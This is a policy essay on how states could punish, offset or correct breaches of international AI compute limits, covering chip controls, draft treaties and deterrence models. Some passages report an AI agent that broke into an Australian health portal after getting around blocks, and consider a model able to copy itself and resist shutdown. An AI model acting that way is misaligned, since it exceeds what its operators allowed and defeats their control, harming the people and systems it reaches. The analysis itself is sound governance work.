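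An agreed compute limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be a much clearer threshold than a "destabilizing" project, and inspections to enforce it would give A better evidence than espionage. Abecassis similarly favoured red lines much earlier in development, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond, but they would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for longer. He pointed out that the original proposal is circular, because A is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to attack projects that it cannot identify without them.

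## Punishing a training run that exceeds an agreed AI limit

Suppose A has offset B's illegal training run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, by catching up or by protecting its own networks, and also wants to leave B worse off than if B had kept to the limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. A could respond in another field, for example with tariffs, but a penalty within AI that leaves B with fewer chips can also cancel part of B's gain, because B needs chips both to run the model it trained and to train the next one.

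### Penalties within AI

The table compares the main options. The timings are rough estimates.

| Penalty | How soon it hurts B | Cost to A | Does it also offset B's gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off rented computing power | Within days or weeks | A's cloud companies lose customers | Yes, if B runs the model or plans its next run on rented chips |
| Stop selling chips | Over a year or more | Chipmakers lose sales, and B invests in its own chips | It slows the next run much more than use of the present model |
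| Sanction the developer | Within weeks or months | Small, if few companies in A deal with it | Only if the developer depends on foreign suppliers |
| Suspend access to A's models | Within days | Lost subscriptions | It can slow work on B's next models |
| Demand stricter inspection | Within days, if B agrees | Inspectors' time, and perhaps inspections in return | Not directly, but A would detect the next run sooner |
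| Give up other agreed limits | Only once A builds something new | Whatever safety those limits gave A | Only if A uses its new freedom to catch up |

A ban on chip sales works slowly because B keeps the chips it already has. Suppose that B owns 100,000 chips, expects 10,000 more each month, and plans a run of 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, four times as large as its last. If sales continue, B will have 220,000 chips in a year and can then finish the run in 210 days. If A stops sales at once, B will still have only 100,000 and the run will take 463 days. Few developers would start such a run, since Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. At $30,000 a chip, the ban would cost A's manufacturers $3.6 billion in sales over the year.

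Sanctions on a single company cost less but may achieve little. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. In June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was then probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download.

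Suspending access to A's models could hurt B sooner than a chip ban. Developers can improve a model through distillation, which means training it on the answers of a more capable model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that American efforts to prevent distillation would affect some Chinese companies sooner than limits on computing power. Distillation helps them refine existing models between major releases, whereas the computing limits mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagships. But a suspension works only if all of A's leading companies join it. As OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, the Chinese developer Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI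 model development*. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

Some shared benefits are poor choices to suspend as a penalty. A channel for reporting AI incidents, like the one the United States and China agreed to open, protects both countries. If A closed it to punish B, A might learn too late that one of B's models had escaped.

B may refuse stricter inspection to protect its military secrets, and A would then need another penalty to enforce the first one. A doesn't need B's consent to give up other limits and can announce the decision in a day, as Reagan did with SALT II, but the announcement alone does B little harm.

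### Evidence from American chip controls

American restrictions on chip exports to China are the closest available evidence of how quickly penalties that restrict a developer's chips take effect. The United States did not impose them in response to a treaty violation, so they can show how losing chips affects a developer, but not whether the threat of losing them would keep a developer within an agreed limit.

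The first US chip controls, in 2022, left large gaps. In 2023, Washington stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through foreign affiliates, and many then rented computing power in overseas data centres, especially in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by 2026 remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

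The Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for computing arrangements abroad above the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, 750 such chips would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A similar rule would therefore cover any rented run that broke the limit in the example, unless the developer split the work among many data centres. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, so even a penalty that A could impose in a day may take three months to affect existing customers.

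The first reports of delays are hard to interpret. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th, when the rule was only a week old. A source familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has more to lose because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer. These are forecasts from inside the companies, and nobody has yet measured the rule's effect.

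If the forecasts are right, the controls will hurt some developers much more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips, and they have priority for the best Chinese ones. Hindustan Times expects smaller companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu to suffer most, because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. Similarly, if a large company in B trained the illegal model, a treaty penalty that banned chip sales to the whole country might bankrupt smaller competitors while the violator kept using its stockpiled chips. A government that planned to cheat could also stockpile chips beforehand.

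The controls affect the use of existing models much less than the training of new ones. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told The Straits Times that companies building AI into their products had hardly noticed the restrictions, because few of them train models. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* said that Chinese processors can already handle many of the tasks involved in running a model. Global Times is state-run and has an interest in playing down the controls, but the claim is plausible, since running a model needs fewer tightly connected chips than training one. In the missile example, a comparable penalty would slow the factory but leave B's 20 extra missiles in their silos.

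Some of the harm falls on other countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Bloomberg found that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* from Tom's Hardware. A treaty penalty with the same effect would give these countries a reason to oppose it, even if they disapproved of the breach.

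The penalty also weakens with time, because suppliers that have already lost the Chinese market can't threaten to withdraw from it. The bank UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. The domestic share can rise simply because foreign chips disappear, so China could reach 90% and still be short of computing power.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

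If the controls had a large effect, it should appear in the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Similarly, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well open-weight models perform hacking tasks compared with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, though AISI did not set out to compare countries. They may not be China's best,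 since a developer can keep its strongest model closed.

Other tests give different impressions of the gap between American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. These gains raise questions about the usefulness of export controls, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But The Decoder reported in August that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models when AISI and CAISI tested its ability to exploit software flaws. On another index, cited by Tom's Hardware in November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The index's publisher had recently changed its method, so the scores are not evidence that the gap suddenly widened.

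None of these measurements can show how much of the gap the controls caused. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier gap for comparison. A narrowing gap might mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up completely. A single number of months also combines Chinese capabilities from different sources. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides these into capabilities based on China's own chips, talent and data and those derived from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and other means.

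Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI also based their results on models released before the November rule. If the gap widens in 2027, the cause could be the rule or the stricter safeguards against distillation that American companies introduced at about the same time. Comparing Chinese developers might help distinguish the two. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fell behind the other two, that would suggest the computing rule was the cause, although the companies also differ in money and staff.

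Given these measurements, A can reasonably expect only a limited effect from a chip penalty. After several years of leaky controls, Chinese developers were still usually less than a year behind. A similar penalty might delay B's next model by several months, but it would probably not stop B from training one.

### Fining the company or punishing the state

A private company may have carried out B's run. B's government could have ordered it, tolerated it or known nothing about it, and A may be unable to tell which.

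Domestic law usually punishes the company. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum is $3 billion. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and 3% of that is about $3 million, so its maximum would be €15 million. The illegal run in the example would cost about $560 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, so the fine would add little to the expense for a small company that could raise that much money.

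The fine would also be hard to collect. A has no power over a company in B that has no offices, customers or bank accounts in A, so B's authorities would have to punish it. They might be willing to if the company had deceived them, but if B's government had ordered the run, it could reimburse the company for the fine.

A penalty on B as a state avoids these problems. A doesn't need to find out who gave the order, and B has a reason to inspect its companies before A's intelligence agencies do. But if B finds a violation late, it also has a reason to hide it. Suppose the penalty is $20 billion and B thinks A has a 40% chance of discovering the run. Hiding the run then costs B $8 billion on average, while confessing costs the full $20 billion. To make confessing the better choice, A would have to cut the penalty for a reported violation to less than $8 billion. A could offer this reduction only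 if B seals the model and fines the company enough to deter others.

### A violator that expects a decisive lead

The threat of a penalty works only if the threatened government expects that it will still be around to face the penalty and won't be able to refuse it. A government that believes its next model will give it a decisive lead may expect that neither its enemies nor its trading partners will be able to punish it afterwards.

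Let *s* be B's estimate of the chance that the run succeeds in this sense, *D* the value of the lead, and *h* the chance that B suffers the penalty *F* if the run does not succeed. If success lets B escape the penalty altogether, and the cost of the run is ignored, A deters B only if

*F* > *sD*/[(1 − *s*)*h*].

Suppose that B values a decisive lead at $1 trillion and *h* is 80%. If B thinks its chance of success is 5%, A needs a penalty of about $66 billion. The penalty needed rises to $313 billion at 20% and $1.25 trillion at 50%. A probably could not impose a $1.25 trillion penalty without a war.

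The loss of future cooperation deters such a government even less. If B discounts the future by 10% a year, losing the agreement for good is equivalent to losing nine years of benefits. But if B also thinks it has a 50% chance each year of winning the race and no longer needing the agreement, the loss falls to about ten months of benefits.

One reply is that B can't be confident of a decisive lead. It doesn't know exactly what A has achieved in secret, how well A's defences will work, or how large a lead would be decisive. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger American lead, "How far ahead is far ahead?" None of them seemed to have a clear answer, and Chinese planners are unlikely to have a better one. In the example, reducing B's confidence from 50% to 5% would cut the necessary penalty by about 95%. Strengthening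 A's own networks makes a decisive lead less likely, so it may deter B more than threatening a heavier penalty would.

This reply has a weakness, because uncertainty also makes B wonder whether A is cheating. In the model above, compliance is worth zero to B, but it could seem disastrous if B fears that A will secretly reach a decisive lead first. The necessary penalty then rises by the expected loss that B hopes to avoid, divided by (1 − *s*)*h*. Good inspections address this fear better than penalties do, because they reassure B about A.

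Another reply is that B would still need foreign chips. A decisive lead would probably take several large runs, and B would need many chips to use its models widely. If A can cut off the supply, it lowers B's chance of success and also makes failure worse for B. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former US official Chris McGuire argued that Chinese chipmaking was probably stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, several years behind the leading edge. More recently, only a fifth of the advanced memory chips from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT were usable.

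Whether this works depends on timing. In the earlier example, B led for about eight months after finishing its illegal model. If B expected to win within those eight months, a sales ban that takes a year to have an effect would come too late, but losing rented chips could disrupt its plans at once. The argument also weakens each year as B's own chip industry grows, so a patient government might comply until it no longer needed foreign suppliers.

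The punishing state also needs something left to withhold. The United States already denies China its best chips, so it could not use the same restriction to punish a future Chinese violation. To create that penalty, an agreement would first have to relax the controls and make continued access conditional on compliance. China would then gain computing power by joining, which would put the United States at a disadvantage if the agreement later failed.

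### Consequences in draft AI treaties

Some proposals for AI treaties make access to chips conditional in this way. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft of a global moratorium, partly modelled on the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published another in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. B's run would be 400 times the ban's threshold. Only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

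The draft sets out a range of consequences, but few of them are mainly punitive.

| Consequence | Whom it reaches | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties under national law | Researchers and organisations | Punitive |
| Extra monitoring or restrictions | The violating state | Mainly corrective |
| Surrender of AI hardware | The violating state | Offsetting, or punitive if it loses much more than it gained |
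| Sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans | The violating state or group | Corrective if they end with the violation, otherwise punitive |
| Sabotage, seizure or military attack | Any state or group developing superintelligence | Offsetting, by stopping the project |
| Surrender of chips on leaving the agreement | The departing state | Offsetting in advance |

Only the penalties under national law are explicitly meant to deter. They must be proportionate to the violation but severe enough to deter others. The draft is much more restrained towards states. It calls sabotage and attacks "Protective Actions", limits them to what is necessary and proportionate, and requires them to stop once the threat is gone. The acting state must announce what would make it stop, either when it begins or as soon as security permits. These limits fit the purpose of offsetting a violation. A state that surrendered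 its chips or lost a data centre would still suffer a heavy loss, but the draft does not base the size of that loss on what would deter others.

This design suits the authors' aim of preventing a machine that they believe could kill everyone. A penalty after the event would be useless, and matching the violation would double the danger. But the authors also present the threat of protective action as a deterrent, which leaves that threat open to Iklé's objection to offsets.

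The procedure is quick by the standards of arms control. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the complaint remains unresolved, it goes to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can demand the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action, but only by consensus, so either country could block a penalty against itself. A surprise inspection also requires consensus.

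A member may take protective action without the Council's approval if it has credible evidence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. In a dispute between the two powers, the accused would therefore have to consent to the Council's milder measures but not to an attack on a data centre. The draft requires the injured state to try measures such as its own sanctions first, except in emergencies, but a training run that might finish within weeks would probably count as an emergency. A better arrangement might let each power impose limited penalties by itself, such as a fixed suspension of chip deliveries, so that it could try these before resorting to sabotage.

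The draft closes a gap in older treaties, which let a state easily withdraw instead of cheating. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that such rules are hard to enforce, and point out that the sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT did not stop its nuclear programme.

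They also describe two stronger mechanisms that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or make new chips that work only while several governments keep renewing the chips' licences. A penalty would then require no embargo or coalition. With the licences, an injured state would only have to refuse a renewal, which should make a response much more likely than it was in most Cold War cases. But either government could also use these mechanisms without a violation, for example to disable the other's data centres at the start of a war over Taiwan.

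## Which purpose fits which kind of AI breach

Many breaches of an AI limit would not deserve a penalty, even if switches that let one state shut off another's chips made one easy to impose. A company might miscount its operations, or a model might turn out more capable than its developers expected. The injured state has to decide what it wants from a response before choosing one, partly because evidence that justifies an offset may not justify a penalty.

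### Where the purposes demand different conduct

| | Offsetting | Punitive | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of proportion | B's gain | The gravity of the breach, with an increase for the chance that B escapes detection or a response | Whatever is enough to change B's mind |
| Evidence A needs | What B can now do | Who decided on the breach, and whether they meant it | What is still wrong, and later whether B has put it right |
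| Speed | Before B can use its gain | Once the evidence is strong, but while other states still connect the penalty with the breach | As soon as A can state a demand |
| Publicity | Optional, unless A goes past the limit itself | Necessary, since the penalty is also meant to deter other states | Private at first, so that B can comply without humiliation |
| End | When B's gain is gone | After a fixed term, even if B has complied | When B complies |

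How sure A must be before it responds depends on how much it would lose from each kind of mistake. Let *H* be the harm A suffers if it acts on a false accusation, and *L* its loss if it fails to act on a true one. A should act once its confidence exceeds *H*/(*H* + *L*). If an unnecessary security upgrade would cost A $1 billion, and leaving its networks exposed to an illegal model would cost $9 billion, A should start the upgrade once it is more than 10% sure of the breach. If a mistaken embargo would cost A $20 billion in trade and trust, and letting a real violation go unpunished would cost $5 billion in later breaches, A should be more than 80% sure before it imposes the embargo.

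A may never be that sure. An essay in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It argues that each additional check may expose valuable secrets, and that protecting those secrets leaves some doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more checks.

If A's response would otherwise break its own obligations, as a matching run would, international law calls it a countermeasure and sets conditions on it. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state may take countermeasures only to make the violator stop and repair the damage, so their purpose is corrective. The commission's commentary, reproduced in ILSA's *Countermeasures*, rules out punishment. A must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and its countermeasure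 must be temporary and as reversible as possible. If A has misjudged the facts, it may itself be violating the law.

A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. According to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a clearly disproportionate measure may reveal a punitive aim. A deterrent penalty is therefore hard to justify as a countermeasure, because the articles make no explicit allowance for undetected breaches. But tribunals do not demand exact equality. In 1978, after France had stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London, arbitrators accepted an American suspension of Air France flights to Los Angeles, even though the American measure had a somewhat harsher economic effect.

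A can avoid these restrictions through acts that are unfriendly but legal, such as ending chip sales it never promised to continue. It can use such acts for any purpose. The parties can also write their own rules on responses into the agreement, and these then replace the general rules.

### Graduated consequences

Few people working on AI agreements have proposed such rules in any detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes penalising violations from preventing them by technical means, and covers only prevention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does not cover enforcement. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to design an "escalation ladder" as an open question and suggests that the US government is best placed to work out how governments should respond to potential violations.

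Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a few escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting state would first ask for clarification, then investigate particular facilities or employees, and then ask for more intrusive access, up to reading the other side's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the suspect shut down some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. It could also impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, to deter a state from committing many ambiguous breaches that together amount to a significant one.

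Most of these steps gather evidence, which A needs for every purpose. A shutdown stops any illegal run in the declared data centres, so it can prevent a gain that A would otherwise have to offset. Partial penalties are harder to defend. Suppose that A is 40% sure that each of five small breaches was deliberate and imposes 40% of the normal penalty each time. The total would equal two full penalties, whether the other state had cheated or had made five honest mistakes.

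### A counting error that the company reports

Suppose a company in B plans a run of exactly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the agreed limit, and assumes its chips will work at 40% of their peak speed. They work at 44%, so the run comes to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The company notices the error afterwards and tells both governments.

Breach A gives the violator almost no advantage to offset. At the recent growth rate, developers increase the computation in their largest runs by 10% about every three weeks. Baker and colleagues also observe that small differences in training computation tend to make only small differences in performance.

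A penalty for reported errors would give companies more reason to count carefully. Without one, they may treat the extra 10% as part of their allowance. But a penalty would also discourage reporting, and A depends on reports to learn of breaches this small. In the earlier example, A's intelligence agencies could estimate B's computation only to within a factor of three, so they would probably miss a 10% excess.

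Correction should therefore come first. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the company could go back to a version saved before the count passed 10<sup>26</sup> and delete the later ones. At $2 per chip per hour, it would lose about $13 million worth of computation. It would then gain nothing from the error and have a reason to leave a margin below the limit next time. Inspectors could also recount the computation used in its other recent runs, in case it had made the same mistake before.

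A penalty becomes appropriate if the errors form a pattern. If honest mistakes are as likely to leave a run below the target as above it, the chance that at least nine of ten runs exceed it is 11/1,024, or about 1%. Inspectors would also have to record the runs that fell short, since a list of violations alone would make any company look guilty. Gomez and Machado similarly argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers for international escalation will work only if governments have agreed on what counts as an incident, including patterns of incidents.

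### A secret run for military advantage

Suppose B's government secretly trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because it wants a better tool for breaking into A's networks. All three purposes apply because B intended the breach, hid it and expected to gain from it.

The case for offsetting is that waiting prolongs the violator's lead. In the earlier example, B led for about eight months after finishing its model, and each week A waits for an answer to a protest adds another week. A can also start offsetting on weak evidence if its first measures break no limit, such as using its permitted models to repair its networks. A training run to match B's needs stronger evidence, and it makes sense only if the two states set the limit to stay level with each other.

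Punishment is easier to justify here than for either of the other breaches, because a larger expected loss might have changed B's decision and other governments will learn from what happens to B. If A only offsets the gain, the cheat Iklé describes loses little more than the cost of the attempt. But A must first establish that B's government ordered the run, which may take months.

A should also demand that B seal or delete the model, since a demand takes little effort and the law of countermeasures requires one. But A should not wait for B to comply before offsetting B's gain. The Soviet Union took more than six years to agree to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and B needs only eight months to use its lead. Some of the gain also cannot be reversed, and Reagan's 1985 directive reserved offsets for violations that could not be corrected.

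A should therefore start with the offset, make its demand at the same time, and impose the penalty once it knows who gave the order. A can cut off B's rented chips early, because that slows the use of the model as well as hurting B. A can relax an offset when inspectors are satisfied that B has sealed the model, but the penalty should run for a fixed term, shortened if B complies quickly. For example, A could suspend chip sales for five years and reduce the term to three if B seals the model within 30 days.

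### A dangerous model that nobody has deployed

In the third case, a company in B stays within the compute limit, but its own tests show that the finished model can copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. The agreement forbids these abilities because a model with them might escape human control. The company has not released the model.

Matching would be the worst response, because A would create a second model of the kind both states fear. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that containing dangerous capabilities may prove prohibitively difficult, and that it is far easier to avoid training such models. Other reciprocal responses would also add to the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements that rely on the threat that if one state stops complying, others will too, and acknowledges that carrying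 out the threat would make the world more dangerous for everyone. A can still strengthen its networks, which would help whether the model escaped or B used it.

A penalty for having trained the model might also backfire. A capability limit depends on developers looking for forbidden abilities, and a company that expects punishment for finding one has a reason not to look. Scher and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their draft treaty. Its research rules, set out in *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It, require penalties severe enough to deter researchers from forbidden work, but also require each country to build a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

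Punishing carelessness can still be justified. A company that trained a stronger version after earlier ones had shown the same abilities took a risk with other people's safety. A penalty for ignoring such warnings gives developers a reason to test more often, whereas they would have reason to test less if they were penalized for what a test found.

Correction should come first, within hours. The company should stop every running copy, disconnect the machines that hold the model and let inspectors from both states supervise its sealing. Shutting down 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $67 million at the same rental price. State A might offer to pay part of this, since it shares the danger and would benefit if the next company also reported promptly. If State B refused to let anyone seal the model, the accident would become a deliberate breach, and State A could then justify a penalty.

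Keeping a model inside a company does not necessarily keep it away from the outside world, as OpenAI found in 2026.

### Breaches that nobody decided on

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

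The damage was small. The portal held aggregate figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the blocks it met, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The incident broke no arms control agreement. But if a treaty had forbidden AI intrusions into other countries' government networks, Australia could have pointed to a clear breach, even though neither the American government nor, apparently, anyone at OpenAI chose to commit it. AI agents that manage training could similarly extend a run past a compute limit without being told to.

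Punishment deters by changing decisions, so it could not have deterred a break-in that nobody had decided to carry out. It could have affected earlier decisions about how tightly to confine the agent, and later ones about when to report the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and the company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days after that. The 54-day delay was mostly a failure of monitoring. OpenAI attributed the later delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A penalty for late reports could have shortened that later delay.

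Australia has chosen roughly this approach. On 10 November, Albanese said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing such harm. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection. The Australian police had not opened an investigation into the June break-in, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

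Parties to an AI agreement would also need a staffed contact point before they could fairly punish anyone for reporting late. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach for nine days.

The same reasoning applies to a penalty against a state. If B's government neither ordered a breach nor knew of it, A can fairly punish B only for what B itself did wrong, such as failing to supervise its companies or hiding the breach after finding it. A treaty could require such supervision. Offsets and corrections do not depend on fault, because a forbidden model is equally dangerous whether or not B's government wanted it.

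B could exploit this distinction by ordering an illegal run and then blaming a company or a malfunctioning agent. Concealment is probably the best evidence against such a claim, since a large secret run usually takes many people. Baker and colleagues list those who would know about one, including the officials who ordered it, the engineers who deceived the monitoring equipment and the staff who ran the data centre. An agent might exceed a limit by accident, but an accident is much less likely to produce false declarations and an undeclared building. A can also watch whether B lets inspectors interview the company's staff, which a government that did not know about the breach has good reason to do.

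### Would a penalty drive the violator out?

A state that faces a heavy penalty may leave the agreement, putting its data centres out of inspectors' reach. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects a great power to comply mainly to protect its reputation if states cannot switch off one another's chips. He also argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. A public penalty damages the violator's reputation and restricts its freedom, so it could give the state less reason to stay.

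In the earlier model, a patient government would lose 1.8*G* if the agreement ended, where *G* is its gain from cheating, and a less patient one would lose 0.8*G*. If B can escape a penalty by leaving the agreement, it will leave when the penalty is larger than that loss. When A detected 80% of breaches and responded to half of those, it needed a penalty of 1.5*G* to deter cheating. It could therefore deter the patient government without driving it out, but not the less patient one.

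If A becomes more reliable, it can use a smaller penalty. With both chances at 90%, A needed a penalty of only about 0.23*G*, which even the less patient government would accept rather than leave. A can also use penalties that continue after B leaves, such as a chip embargo. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that withdraws remains exposed to sabotage or attack if it tries to build superintelligence.

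How quickly a member can leave also depends on the notice period. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of a non-member that starts building. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months. The limit must also bind B throughout the notice period, since the illegal run in the example takes 116 days and would otherwise finish within Finke's four months.

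The objection is strongest for the counting error, where a heavy penalty could drive a state that meant to comply out of the agreement. It also matters for the uncontrolled model, because inspectors would lose access to it if B left. It is much weaker for the secret run, because B has already stopped observing the limit while still benefiting from everyone else's restraint, and if A ignores the breach to keep B in, other members will expect the same treatment.

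### Abandoning the limit under cover of repair

An injured state may welcome a breach because it wanted to exceed the limit anyway. The International Law Commission acknowledges in its commentary that countermeasures are open to abuse, especially between states of unequal power. The United States exceeded the SALT II limit in 1986 with a bomber that it would have converted even if the Soviets had complied. An AI company in A that had been waiting to train a larger model would have the same interest in calling that training an offset.

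AI makes this abuse easier because A's estimate of B's gain is so uncertain. In the earlier example, A estimated from its intelligence that B had used between 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 6.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If B had used the lower amount and A matched the higher one, A would have used more than three times as much computation on its model as B and could still claim to be restoring the balance.

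One reply is that an agreement can restrict the offset in advance. It could let A match only the lower estimate until inspectors have better evidence. It could also require A to start with measures within the limit and to publish its reasons, the size of its run and the conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for attacks on AI projects, but either the United States or China could block a finding that it had misused the rule. Permission to offset would be harder to abuse if it expired after, say, six months unless both the injured state and a neutral panel renewed it.

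These rules would work less well for models than for missiles, because A can scrap 20 missiles when B does, but its engineers would still know how to train a larger model. The agreement could at least require A to seal its matching model once B has sealed the illegal one, with inspectors present for both. A would keep some knowledge, but it could not openly keep using the model it built in response to B's breach.

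When a limit is meant to prevent loss of control, the agreement should forbid matching a breach altogether. A would lose a quick way to catch up, and its government would have to accept that when it signed. If A insisted on a right to match, B would have reason to doubt that A feared the technology as much as it claimed.
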